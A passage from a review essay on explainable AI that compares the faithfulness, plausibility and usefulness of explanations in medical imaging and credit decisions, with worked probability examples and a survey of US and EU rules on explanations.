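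The eleven studies that used examples, such as similar past cases or counterfactual images, had the most consistently positive results. In one, showing similar cases raised the accuracy of 16 readers from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten readers saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the AI. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such displays work because the reader has to compare alternatives, whereas a highlighted area requires only a glance.

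In the study that they consider the strongest evidence for examples, 118 participants were randomly assigned to counterfactual images, LIME or another attribution method. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and none of these outcomes measures decisions. Xu and colleagues' results are also evidence against examples as a general remedy. Lay people who saw similar images lost more accuracy when the AI was wrong than those who saw heatmaps, perhaps because the images all had the same label as the prediction, so they had no alternative to compare it with.

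Six studies used explanations based on medical concepts. The largest collected ratings from 46 clinicians at six hospitals, who judged explanations of obstetric ultrasound useful in about three-quarters of cases. For prostate MRI, two studies with ten radiologists each found no benefit from attribution methods, while a third with seven radiologists reported better scoring with interactive concept-based explanations. The three studies used different designs, so the difference in results may not be due to the type of explanation.

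Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as whether there is one. Their comparison is uneven, because the favourable results for examples and concepts come from a few studies, several with 16 or fewer clinicians. Across the whole review, the median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 studies as at high risk of bias. Heatmaps may look worse partly because researchers have tested them more often and in larger experiments.

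### Expertise, task and order

Several experiments suggest that less experienced people gain more from explanations. The junior clinicians improved most in the insulin study, and Nicolson and colleagues cite work in which explanations helped people who were not X-ray specialists but did not significantly improve specialists' results. But Chanda and colleagues found no relation between dermatologists' years of experience and their gain, although their earlier study had found larger gains among those who used dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) more often. Spitzer and colleagues also found broadly similar effects for more and less experienced radiologists.

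An explanation may help most when readers know enough to check it but would not have reached the answer alone. A junior doctor who overlooked a high blood sugar reading can still recognise that it is a sensible reason for more insulin. Most of Xu and colleagues' lay participants had no way to check whether an irregular border really indicated cancer, so they treated the explanation as evidence. Much of the data fits this account, but testing it would require people with several levels of skill to do the same task with and without explanations. Xu and colleagues' comparison of physicians and medical students comes closest to such a test.

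The tasks also differed in whether people could verify what an explanation pointed to. A radiologist told that a scan shows a ring-shaped lesion can look for one. A heatmap shows where to look but not what the model found there. The sonographers saw patches of other fetuses' heads, which they do not normally use as evidence, and one objected that no one could analyse such an area with the naked eye.

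Another difference is how much people could gain simply by following the model, as in the used-car experiment. In Xu and colleagues' melanoma task, lay people were right 69.7% of the time without AI, while the classifier was right for 83.3% of the images, so just following it more often would improve their average result. Specialists who are already as accurate as the model would benefit less from doing so, or might do worse. In their main comparisons, Chanda and colleagues and Nicolson and colleagues give only overall accuracy or error, which can hide this effect.

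The order of the conditions may explain why some of the effects were small. The dermatologists, sonographers, neurosurgeons and insulin prescribers all saw the prediction first and the explanation in a later stage. Spitzer et al. and Xu et al. assigned people to separate groups, which avoids anchoring and practice effects between stages but makes the results depend on whether the groups were equally skilled. Their studies found both the largest gain from an explanation and the clearest evidence of harm.

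It may also matter whether clinicians form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned half of these conditions to show the AI's advice first. Among physicians with written explanations, this raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points, so the researchers recommend asking clinicians for their own diagnosis first. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of format and order, leaving only about 19 in each group, so the increase corresponds to roughly four doctors. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders for either physicians or lay people. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards.

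## Why passing one test does not show passing the other

Doctors often use an explanation to decide whether to believe the prediction it comes with. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, saw neurosurgeons do this with heatmaps of brain scans. The surgeons tended to assume a heatmap showed exactly how the model had decided, and accepted or rejected the model's suggestion depending on whether the highlighted areas made medical sense. Whether this habit improves decisions depends on how often wrong predictions come with sensible explanations, and a faithfulness test does not measure that.

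### When a sensible explanation is evidence

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its explanations look sensible to a clinician for 90% of the right predictions and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 predictions, 800 are right, and 720 of those have explanations that look sensible. So do 60 of the 200 wrong predictions. When an explanation looks sensible, the chance that the prediction is right therefore rises from 80% to 92% (720 out of 780). When it doesn't, the chance falls to 36% (80 out of 220).

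Now suppose that another method's explanations look sensible 90% of the time whether the prediction is right or wrong:

| | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Chance that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method, sensible | 720 | 60 | 92% |
| First method, odd | 80 | 140 | 36% |
| Second method, sensible | 720 | 180 | 80% |
| Second method, odd | 80 | 20 | 80% |

With the second method, the chance stays at 80% whatever the explanation looks like, so any confidence the clinician gains from a sensible one is unearned. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why:

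odds of being right, given a sensible explanation = odds beforehand × (share of right predictions with a sensible explanation ÷ share of wrong predictions with one)

The odds beforehand are 4 to 1. The first method multiplies them by 0.9/0.3, giving 12 to 1, and the second multiplies them by 1.

A clinician who acts on the second method's explanations can do worse than one who ignores them. Suppose a clinician making a yes-or-no decision has no other information, follows every prediction whose explanation looks sensible and reverses the rest. The clinician would be right in 860 of 1,000 cases with the first method and 740 with the second, compared with 800 from always following the model. Yet a study that rated only plausibility would rank the second method higher, because its explanations look sensible in 900 cases, compared with 780 for the first.

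An explanation can be faithful without helping a doctor tell whether the prediction is correct. Imagine a chest X-ray model that reports pneumonia whenever it finds a dense white patch in a lung. The model is right when the patch is an infection and wrong when it is a tumour. A faithful heatmap marks the patch in both cases, because the patch is what the model used, so the doctor sees the correct area of the lung highlighted whether or not the diagnosis is right.

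*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models, too, can faithfully explain a wrong prediction. An unfaithful explanation can be more helpful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, random highlights looked convincing only when the system was right.

The 92% also holds only if the explanation adds something the clinician did not already know. If the explanation looks sensible because it mentions a fever the clinician has already taken into account, treating it as new evidence counts the fever twice.

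### How well real explanations separate right from wrong

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured this separation for language models. The study divided answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without seeing the model's justification. The score is the rater's accuracy after seeing the justification, averaged over the four groups. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time.

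In a small experiment, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-level math problems. They judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the justification. The students could evidently check many of the answers themselves, so justifications might still help people with problems they cannot solve.

For larger comparisons, the researchers used three language models as raters. Justifications from more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because the raters had more trouble spotting the wrong answers. One model's justifications also became less useful for catching errors after preference training, which teaches a model to write the kind of answer people prefer. They led raters to reject 72% of the wrong arithmetic answers that they would otherwise have accepted before this training, and 60% afterwards. In the worked example,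 this is like raising the share of wrong predictions with sensible explanations above 30%. A developer could improve a model's accuracy and prose and still leave users less able to spot the remaining errors.

Readers may overlook a useful signal in an explanation and rely on other features. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) compared the features that predicted a correct answer with those that predicted which explanation people would choose. Correct answers were associated with good understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, as rated by a language model, whereas people tended to choose explanations with quotations and overlapping words.

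Whether an explanation method helps people tell correct predictions from wrong ones can also depend on the task. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images with the same label. On photographs of everyday things, the similar images raised participants' accuracy from 72.4% to 76.1%. When the label was wrong, these images often showed something visibly different from the photograph, such as a bird with another colour pattern.

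On photographs of dogs, the same display lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. The drop came from images that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the classifier. The similar images often showed a breed almost identical to the real one, so a wrong label looked right to non-experts. On unaltered photographs, the similar images were the best display. The classifier and the method of choosing examples were the same throughout, so a single score for the method could not have predicted both results.

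### Do the scores predict how people perform?

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether three common heatmap scores predicted people's accuracy. For Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22, where 1 would be perfect. In the other cases they were between −0.12 and 0.07. All three scores measure plausibility, because they measure how well a heatmap matches a box that a person drew around the object. The weak correlations therefore do not show that faithfulness is unimportant to users, although researchers sometimes cite them as evidence for this. The calculation also covered only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it could not show whether a better score helps people catch errors.

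Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a faithfulness score based on the deletion curve. Their 1,150 participants studied a classifier's predictions for 15 images, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its output for new images without heatmaps. The researchers call the result "utility", but it measures simulatability, since nobody had to decide what the true answer was.

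Heatmaps helped most with a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background of the photograph. People who had learned from Grad-CAM did about a third better on the study's main score than people who had seen no explanations. The best methods gave a gain of 13% on a task with two families of leaves, and no method helped significantly with two species of fox. Methods that were more faithful, as measured by deletion scores, did not help people more. If anything, the relationship was negative, and some of the least helpful methods were among the most faithful.

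The study by Colin and colleagues is weak evidence against faithfulness itself, because it covers only six methods and three tasks, and a deletion score partly measures how a model responds to unfamiliar images. Colin and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps failed because they do not show what the model detected in the highlighted area. For example, a heatmap can show that a model relies on a fox's ears without showing which ear shape it associates with which species. The more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less the heatmaps helped.

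Heatmaps unrelated to the classifier had different effects in the two experiments. In Colin and colleagues' study, they left people slightly worse at predicting the model in two of the three tasks. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, they came from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in any picture. On unaltered everyday photographs, with results weighted by how often each kind of case occurs, people shown any of three types of heatmap, including this one, did 6 to 8 percentage points better than software that accepted labels above a certain confidence. People shown only the label and confidence score did 4 points better than the software. An object finder can help people judge a label because it gives them information about the picture, but it doesn't give them the information about the model that they need to predict it.

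#### Setting the faithfulness exactly

Comparing real methods has a further problem, because their explanations differ in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this by simulating both the data and the AI. Each of their 200 participants saw wavy lines that the supposed AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a short stretch contained an added peak or valley. Other peaks and valleys of similar size made that stretch hard to find without help. A heatmap covered all of it or missed part of it, depending on the group, but looked the same otherwise. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's class for 20 more lines:

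| Overlap between the heatmap and the true stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. Faithfulness clearly mattered, since the two lower groups did much worse than the group with perfect heatmaps. But the drop from 70% to 55% overlap made no meaningful difference, and the results were inconclusive for the drop from 100% to 85%. Raising a faithfulness score from 55% to 70% may not help users, and earlier comparisons may have found no effect because the methods differed too little in faithfulness.

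Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants predicted the AI no better than chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their success at predicting the AI only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so user satisfaction would be a poor way to detect unfaithful explanations. The simulated AI was designed to always be right, so the experiment shows an effect on simulatability but does not test whether people would catch a model's mistakes.

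There is a similar gap between computed scores and people's opinions of counterfactuals. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals, all of which changed the model's output. Six of seven standard metrics had almost no correlation with the ratings overall. In the mushroom dataset, people preferred counterfactuals that changed fewer features, while in the obesity dataset they preferred more varied changes. With at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, and it measured perceived quality instead of decisions. The ranking of two methods can reverse when researchers measure people's performance instead of asking their opinions, according to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heatmaps.

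*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) found that people can miss what a heatmap is meant to show without noticing. In its experiment, 50 people used heatmaps to judge which concept mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Sixteen heatmap methods on brain scans

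Jin and colleagues tested the faithfulness and plausibility of 16 heatmap methods, including LIME, Grad-CAM and several versions of SHAP. They applied the methods to networks that classified gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as lower or higher grade with about 88% accuracy. The networks used four types of MRI scan for each patient, and different types show different features of a tumour.

Most of the heatmaps were faithful at a coarse level, in that they ranked the four scan types in roughly the right order of importance, though the results varied widely between patients. To find the right order, the researchers blanked out whole scan types, recorded how the network's accuracy changed, and used Shapley values to calculate how much each type mattered. They could not test Grad-CAM and two other methods this way because those methods gave one heatmap for all four types.

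The researchers tested the finer detail by training another network on artificial scans. The tumour's shape always matched the grade in one scan type and matched it 70% of the time in another. When the two shapes indicated different grades, the network almost always followed the first, so a perfect heatmap would highlight only the tumour in that scan type and score 1. The best of the 16 methods, guided backpropagation, scored 0.49, and 14 scored 0.23 or less.

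Guided backpropagation is also the method whose heatmaps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. It may have done well on the artificial scans because it outlines objects that stand out, as the artificial tumours did. LIME scored only 0.05 on those scans but had the best result of the 16 methods when the researchers removed features in order of importance. A hospital could easily choose a method based on one of these tests that it would have rejected based on the other.

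Six neurosurgeons rated how closely the heatmaps matched their clinical judgement. They gave SmoothGrad the highest average, 0.7 out of 1, although it had scored 0.03 on the artificial scans. The surgeons also agreed little with each other. One marked down a heatmap that located the tumour well, because it emphasised a different scan type from the one the surgeon relied on. If the network did use the scan type that the heatmap emphasised, the surgeon was marking down an accurate explanation.

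Jin and colleagues then asked whether doctors could use plausibility to spot wrong predictions. They calculated how much of each heatmap lay inside the tumour, giving more weight to the more important scan types, and compared the scores for right and wrong predictions. The difference was statistically significant for 12 of the 16 methods, but the scores overlapped so much that they doubt a doctor could use them. This is close to the second method in the worked example.

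The study used the calculated score as a proxy for the surgeons' opinions, but the two were only moderately correlated (0.43). It therefore does not directly show whether the surgeons' own ratings could separate right predictions from wrong ones. That would have been difficult to determine with six surgeons who seldom agreed.

### Are better decisions enough?

One response is to stop asking about faithfulness, because patients benefit from the right treatment whether or not the explanation reflects how the model made its prediction. Guo and colleagues, who value explanations by the decisions they improve, describe faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for human understanding. On this view, a written rationale can serve as a second opinion about the patient. If it points out a faint fracture, the doctor can see the fracture on the X-ray whether or not the model used it. Doctors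 already value colleagues' reasons without checking that those reasons produced the diagnosis.

The object-finding program in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment supports this view, and so does a method that Zhu and colleagues developed for mathematics. Zhu's method compares an answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and rewrites the justification to expose inconsistencies. The new text is no longer a record of how the model reached its answer, but it helped language-model raters judge whether the answer was right. The improvement came from information that the original justification lacked, and changing the justification's style did not help.

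The argument depends on readers knowing that the text describes the patient rather than the model. A doctor who reads that low blood pressure triggered an alert may conclude that a badly fitted cuff caused a false alarm. That conclusion is about the model, and it is wrong if the model relied on something else, even if the text is a sound comment on the patient. The neurosurgeons assumed that heatmaps were faithful, which suggests that many readers would make this mistake unless they were told otherwise on the display.

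A second opinion should also be independent of the first. In the melanoma and chest X-ray experiments of the previous section, the text generator received the prediction before it wrote, so it could produce a good case for a wrong answer. A system that assesses the patient's data without receiving the prediction would be more informative. If both systems are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make mistakes independently, their agreement raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 94%. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but a hospital can measure it.

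### The case for faithfulness first

The 90% and 30% in the worked example describe one group of patients and one version of a model. Suppose the software's predictions are right only 60% of the time at another hospital. Even if the two percentages stay the same, a prediction with a sensible explanation now has an 82% chance of being right, instead of 92%. If the explanations come from a text generator that makes errors there sound as sensible as right answers, the chance is only 60%. Clinicians who had learned to trust sensible explanations would have no warning of the drop.

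A faithful explanation might help doctors notice new errors. If the errors came from a shortcut, such as a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful heatmap would highlight the tag. This is the best argument for testing faithfulness before usefulness. When explanations help only because good prose happened to accompany right answers, the benefit can disappear unnoticed, whereas explanations that help because they reflect what the model does have some chance of revealing when it starts doing something else. Jin and colleagues also want faithfulness tested first, because doctors already assume an explanation is faithful when they use it to judge a prediction.

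Faithful explanations can help users notice new errors only if those errors look different from correct predictions. For example, a faithful heatmap would not show that a hospital treats more patients with lung tumours that resemble pneumonia. Current faithfulness tests are also too inconsistent to use as a strict entry requirement. Choosing methods by deletion score would have favoured some of the least helpful ones in Colin and colleagues' experiment, and LIME would have ranked first or nearly last on the brain scans, depending on the test.

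Faithfulness and benefit are both measured on particular inputs, so either may change with a new scanner. A hospital would need to measure both again after a change of patients or model. Faithfulness is a reason to expect that the benefit has lasted, but the hospital can confirm this only by examining new decisions.

### The case for validating the model instead

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that thorough validation, both where a model was developed and elsewhere, achieves what people want from explanations more directly. In the worked example, the most important number, 80%, comes from validation. The explanation only adjusts that number, and knowing by how much requires comparing explanations of right and wrong predictions, which again requires checking the predictions against outcomes.

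*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) defends this priority by comparing AI with the rest of medicine. Doctors often make decisions they cannot fully explain, and they use treatments whose mechanism nobody understands if good evidence shows that the treatments work. London argues that when causal knowledge is incomplete, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy. A doctor who can explain why a treatment should work but has no good evidence that it does may be relying on a wrong theory.

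Validation can also help with individual patients. A model that is right for 80% of scans overall might be right for 95% of those from one machine, which produces two-thirds of all scans, and for only 50% of the rest. A doctor who sees the relevant figure beside each prediction would learn more about when to trust it than from the first method's sensible explanation in the worked example, and would not have to interpret a heatmap. Guo and colleagues point out that even a general statement of a model's accuracy can be more useful than a detailed explanation if it leads people to rely on their own knowledge at the right times.

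Guo and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which adding explanations did not significantly improve decisions. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* warns against requiring explanations of black-box models, because at present those explanations would have to be post hoc.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may ignore an accurate model, misunderstand it or follow it at the wrong times. A somewhat less accurate model that clinicians understand could therefore lead to better health, and Hatherley and colleagues suggest that automatically preferring accurate black boxes could lead to deaths. Their argument supports models that clinicians can read directly more than it supports adding heatmaps to other models. A trial comparing health outcomes under interpretable models and black boxes could test their claim.

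Validation can miss a model's reliance on shortcuts when the test data contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier did well on held-out posts because they had the same message headers as the training posts. Its accuracy would probably have dropped on data from elsewhere, but the developers would still have needed to find the cause. A refused loan applicant also cannot learn from validation which part of the application counted against them.

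The case for putting validation first is very strong when deciding whether to use a model at all. An explanation cannot make up for a model being wrong too often, and a well-validated model can be worth using without one. The case is weaker when someone needs to know why the model produced a particular output, because accuracy figures do not contain that information.

### Matching the test to the use

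People use explanations for different purposes, and the purpose determines which test an explanation has to pass:

| Use of the explanation | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to follow a prediction | Usefulness, with separate results for right and wrong predictions |
| Drawing attention to something in the patient's data | Usefulness, and a check that the finding is really there |
| Predicting what the model will do with similar patients | Simulatability |
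| Finding out whether the model uses a shortcut or a forbidden characteristic | Faithfulness, and a check that reviewers notice the problem |
| Telling a refused applicant what counted against them | Faithfulness, and a check that the applicant understands the reasons |
| Deciding whether the model is accurate enough to use | Neither; this needs validation of the model |

For the first two uses, saving time can count as a benefit. Lago and colleagues would call an explanation useful if medical professionals did the task equally well but faster. As with accuracy, a time saving means little unless the test includes wrong predictions at a realistic rate.

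The two uses that need faithfulness also involve a human reader. An auditor may overlook a highlighted hospital tag, and an applicant may misread an accurate reason and correct the wrong thing. These uses therefore also need a test with people, but it has to measure whether those people reach true conclusions about the model, not whether doctors diagnose more patients correctly.

A single display often serves several purposes. A nurse might use an alert's list of reasons to find an abnormal result quickly, and a safety committee might later use the same list to investigate why the model missed a patient. If a trial showed that the list helped nurses, that would give the committee no reason to believe it. The list might also fail to help nurses even if it had a good faithfulness score.

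## What regulators ask of an explanation

US and European laws provide explanations to several kinds of recipient. A refused borrower can learn what counted against them, a doctor can check the basis of a recommendation, and a bank or hospital can learn how to interpret a system it has bought. The main legal texts do not use "faithfulness" or "usefulness" as researchers do, but their wording shows how far each depends on them:

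| Rule | Who receives the explanation | Must it describe what the model did? | Must it help the recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US credit) | The refused applicant | Yes | Helping applicants is a purpose, but lenders need not show that it happens |
| 21st Century Cures Act (US clinical software) | The clinician | Implied, with no set test | The clinician must be able to review the basis of the recommendation |
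| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person the automated decision is about | Yes | The person must be able to understand and challenge the decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The organisation using the system and its staff | Not stated | They must be able to interpret the output and use it properly |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by the decision | In part | The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" |

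None of them requires an experiment showing that people decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone.

### Credit refusals in the United States

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. It requires a creditor who turns down an applicant to give the principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires those reasons to be faithful to the decision. They must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

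The reasons in the notice must be accurate, not just plausible. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice has to include it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. A lender also cannot tick the nearest reason on a sample form if none matches its own. In an example from the regulation's appendix, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Disclosing the key factors behind an applicant's credit score, as another law requires, is not enough either, because even a faithful explanation of the score does not give the reasons for the lender's own decision.

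But the notice can be brief. The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB does not require a specific number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes behind the notice. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain why they refused applicants, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so that they could improve or correct errors in their records. Deterring discrimination requires faithful explanations, because a lender could otherwise hide a discriminatory reason behind a harmless one. Educating applicants also requires reasons that they can understand and act on, but the official interpretation does not require lenders to check whether they can.

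#### Two accepted methods, two possible answers

The official interpretation accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who passed narrowly, or with the average among all applicants, and name the factors with the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results to either of these. A made-up scorecard shows that the two methods can disagree:

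| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who narrowly passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Use of available credit | 10 | 25 | 30 |

The applicant is 10 points short on credit history and 15 short on credit use when compared with those who narrowly passed, so credit use ranks first. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 30 and 20, and credit history ranks first. The regulation allows either ranking, although the model and the applicant are the same. The sepsis score had the same baseline problem, which arises here even though the model is simple enough for anyone to read.

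Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on the others, so a lender first needs a way to divide the score among the inputs.

#### What changed in 2025 and 2026

A 2022 CFPB circular stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms, and a 2023 circular covered the proper use of the sample forms. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but adds that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the withdrawn guidance. Lenders and applicants lost an explicit statement that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse lenders from the duty, but the duty remains because it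 comes from the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation, which the withdrawal did not affect.

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending criterion that looked neutral could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group. The bureau holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise this kind of liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July, but it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues note that lenders must still send notices and still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

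The rule affects statistical testing of lenders more than it affects notices. A notice lists the factors that counted against one applicant, so it could never show that a neutral factor excludes one group more often than another. A separate May 2026 rule removed the reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, so outsiders have less data to check whether stated reasons follow a pattern.

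### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to produce reasons from models that are not simple scorecards. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. It has five steps:

1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Calculate how much higher the refused applicant's predicted risk of default is than the reference's. The procedure measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default.
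3. Divide this difference among the inputs using Shapley values, with the reference applicant as the baseline.
4. Treat closely related inputs, such as several measures of late payment, as a single factor.
5. Give the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

With a single reference applicant, the calculation requires only running the model on mixtures of the two applications. Nair and colleagues consider this manageable for up to about 20 inputs.

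They demonstrated the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, using a neural network with ten inputs and a rule that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 25%. One refused applicant had a predicted risk of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference. Credit age (the time since the applicant's first loan or card) accounted for 59% of the difference, and recent credit inquiries for 36%. The notice would give these two reasons.

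For another applicant, who had overdue accounts, grouping the inputs changed the result. Before grouping, the four largest shares were 31% for the number of accounts at least 30 days late, 29% for the amount overdue, 27% for credit age and 17% for a second count of late accounts. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because other inputs had negative shares.) A notice listing these four reasons would have reported the same problem three times. After grouping, late payment accounted for 76% and credit age for 30%.

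However, grouping makes the reasons less specific. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for a group of credit card measures does not show whether the problem was heavy use of the available credit, a high balance or a low limit. A group's share also generally differs from the sum of its members' shares, so a lender cannot calculate it by adding up ordinary SHAP output. In Nair and colleagues' example, the separate shares of the three late-payment inputs add up to 4.55, but their share as a group is 4.48.

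Nair and colleagues also argue that a lending model should be constrained so that, for example, more late payments can never lower the predicted risk, because its decisions would otherwise be hard to explain reasonably. Their constrained network was slightly more accurate on test data than an unconstrained one (AUC 0.797 versus 0.787). The data were simulated to follow such patterns, so the comparison does not show that the constraint would improve accuracy on real data.

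#### Which reference applicant?

Shanklin and colleagues examine which parts of the procedure the law and the purposes of the notice can justify. They conclude that the reference should be close to the line between approval and refusal. The notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, the first method in the official interpretation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying. The procedure allows such a reference, but the demonstration used the 75th percentile of each input, which made the reference a very safe applicant.

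In log-odds, the published figures put the refusal threshold of 25% at −1.10, the first applicant at −0.88 and the reference at −4.12. The applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the procedure explains the full difference of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference. About 93% of that difference lies below the threshold, because the reference is far safer than the bank required. The inquiries alone accounted for 1.17. They showed little interaction with other inputs, so having no recent inquiries would probably have been enough for approval, as would a longer credit history. An applicant would not learn from a notice listing the two reasons in order of size that either change alone would probably have been enough.

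Using the nearest point on the approval line as the reference also has drawbacks. Nair and colleagues point out that the line is an estimate, and that a reference which varies between applicants is harder to explain to customers. Using the nearest point could also hide a reason. If the nearest approved application differed from the real one only in the number of inquiries, credit age would get a share of zero, however much it had raised the risk. An average of applicants who narrowly passed, as in the official interpretation, is less likely to hide a reason in this way.

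#### Effects that two factors produce together

The notice's purposes do not determine how to treat joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high credit use raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Reduction if the applicant corrects only this factor |
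|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the applicant's record overstated their credit use, the notice would give them no reason to look for the error.

One reason to divide the joint effect is that it avoids counting the same 4 points twice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a flaw. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open and ask lenders who use Shapley shares to explain how the resulting notice serves applicants. A notice with four reasons would avoid the problem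 in this example because it would name every factor, but the problem could recur in a model with more factors.

### Clinical software in the United States

Under US law, some clinical software must explain its recommendations to avoid regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals from tests and monitors, it must work with medical information, and it must support health professionals' decisions. Fourth, it must be intended to let those professionals "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations.

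Critics of the Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on these conditions, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it went beyond the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced it on 6 January 2026 and issued the current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January. The four statutory conditions are the same as before. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the fourth condition in other ways. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give clinicians:

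- its purpose, intended users and patient population;
- the inputs it needs, why they are relevant and what quality they must have;
- a plain-language description of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs.

Only the last item has to differ from patient to patient. It addresses a problem Kamalov found in dementia predictions, where the attributions assigned importance to tests that patients had never had. The FDA also considers it helpful for clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, such as which criteria in a treatment guideline the patient met. The third item is mostly about validating the model, so the guidance partly reflects the view that evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation of each output.

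The statute implies that an explanation must be faithful, because no one could review the basis of a recommendation from an explanation that misrepresented the software. But the guidance recommends no test of faithfulness, though it mentions that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the fourth condition. Such testing could show that clinicians understand the display, but not that the display matches the model or that clinicians make fewer mistakes with it.

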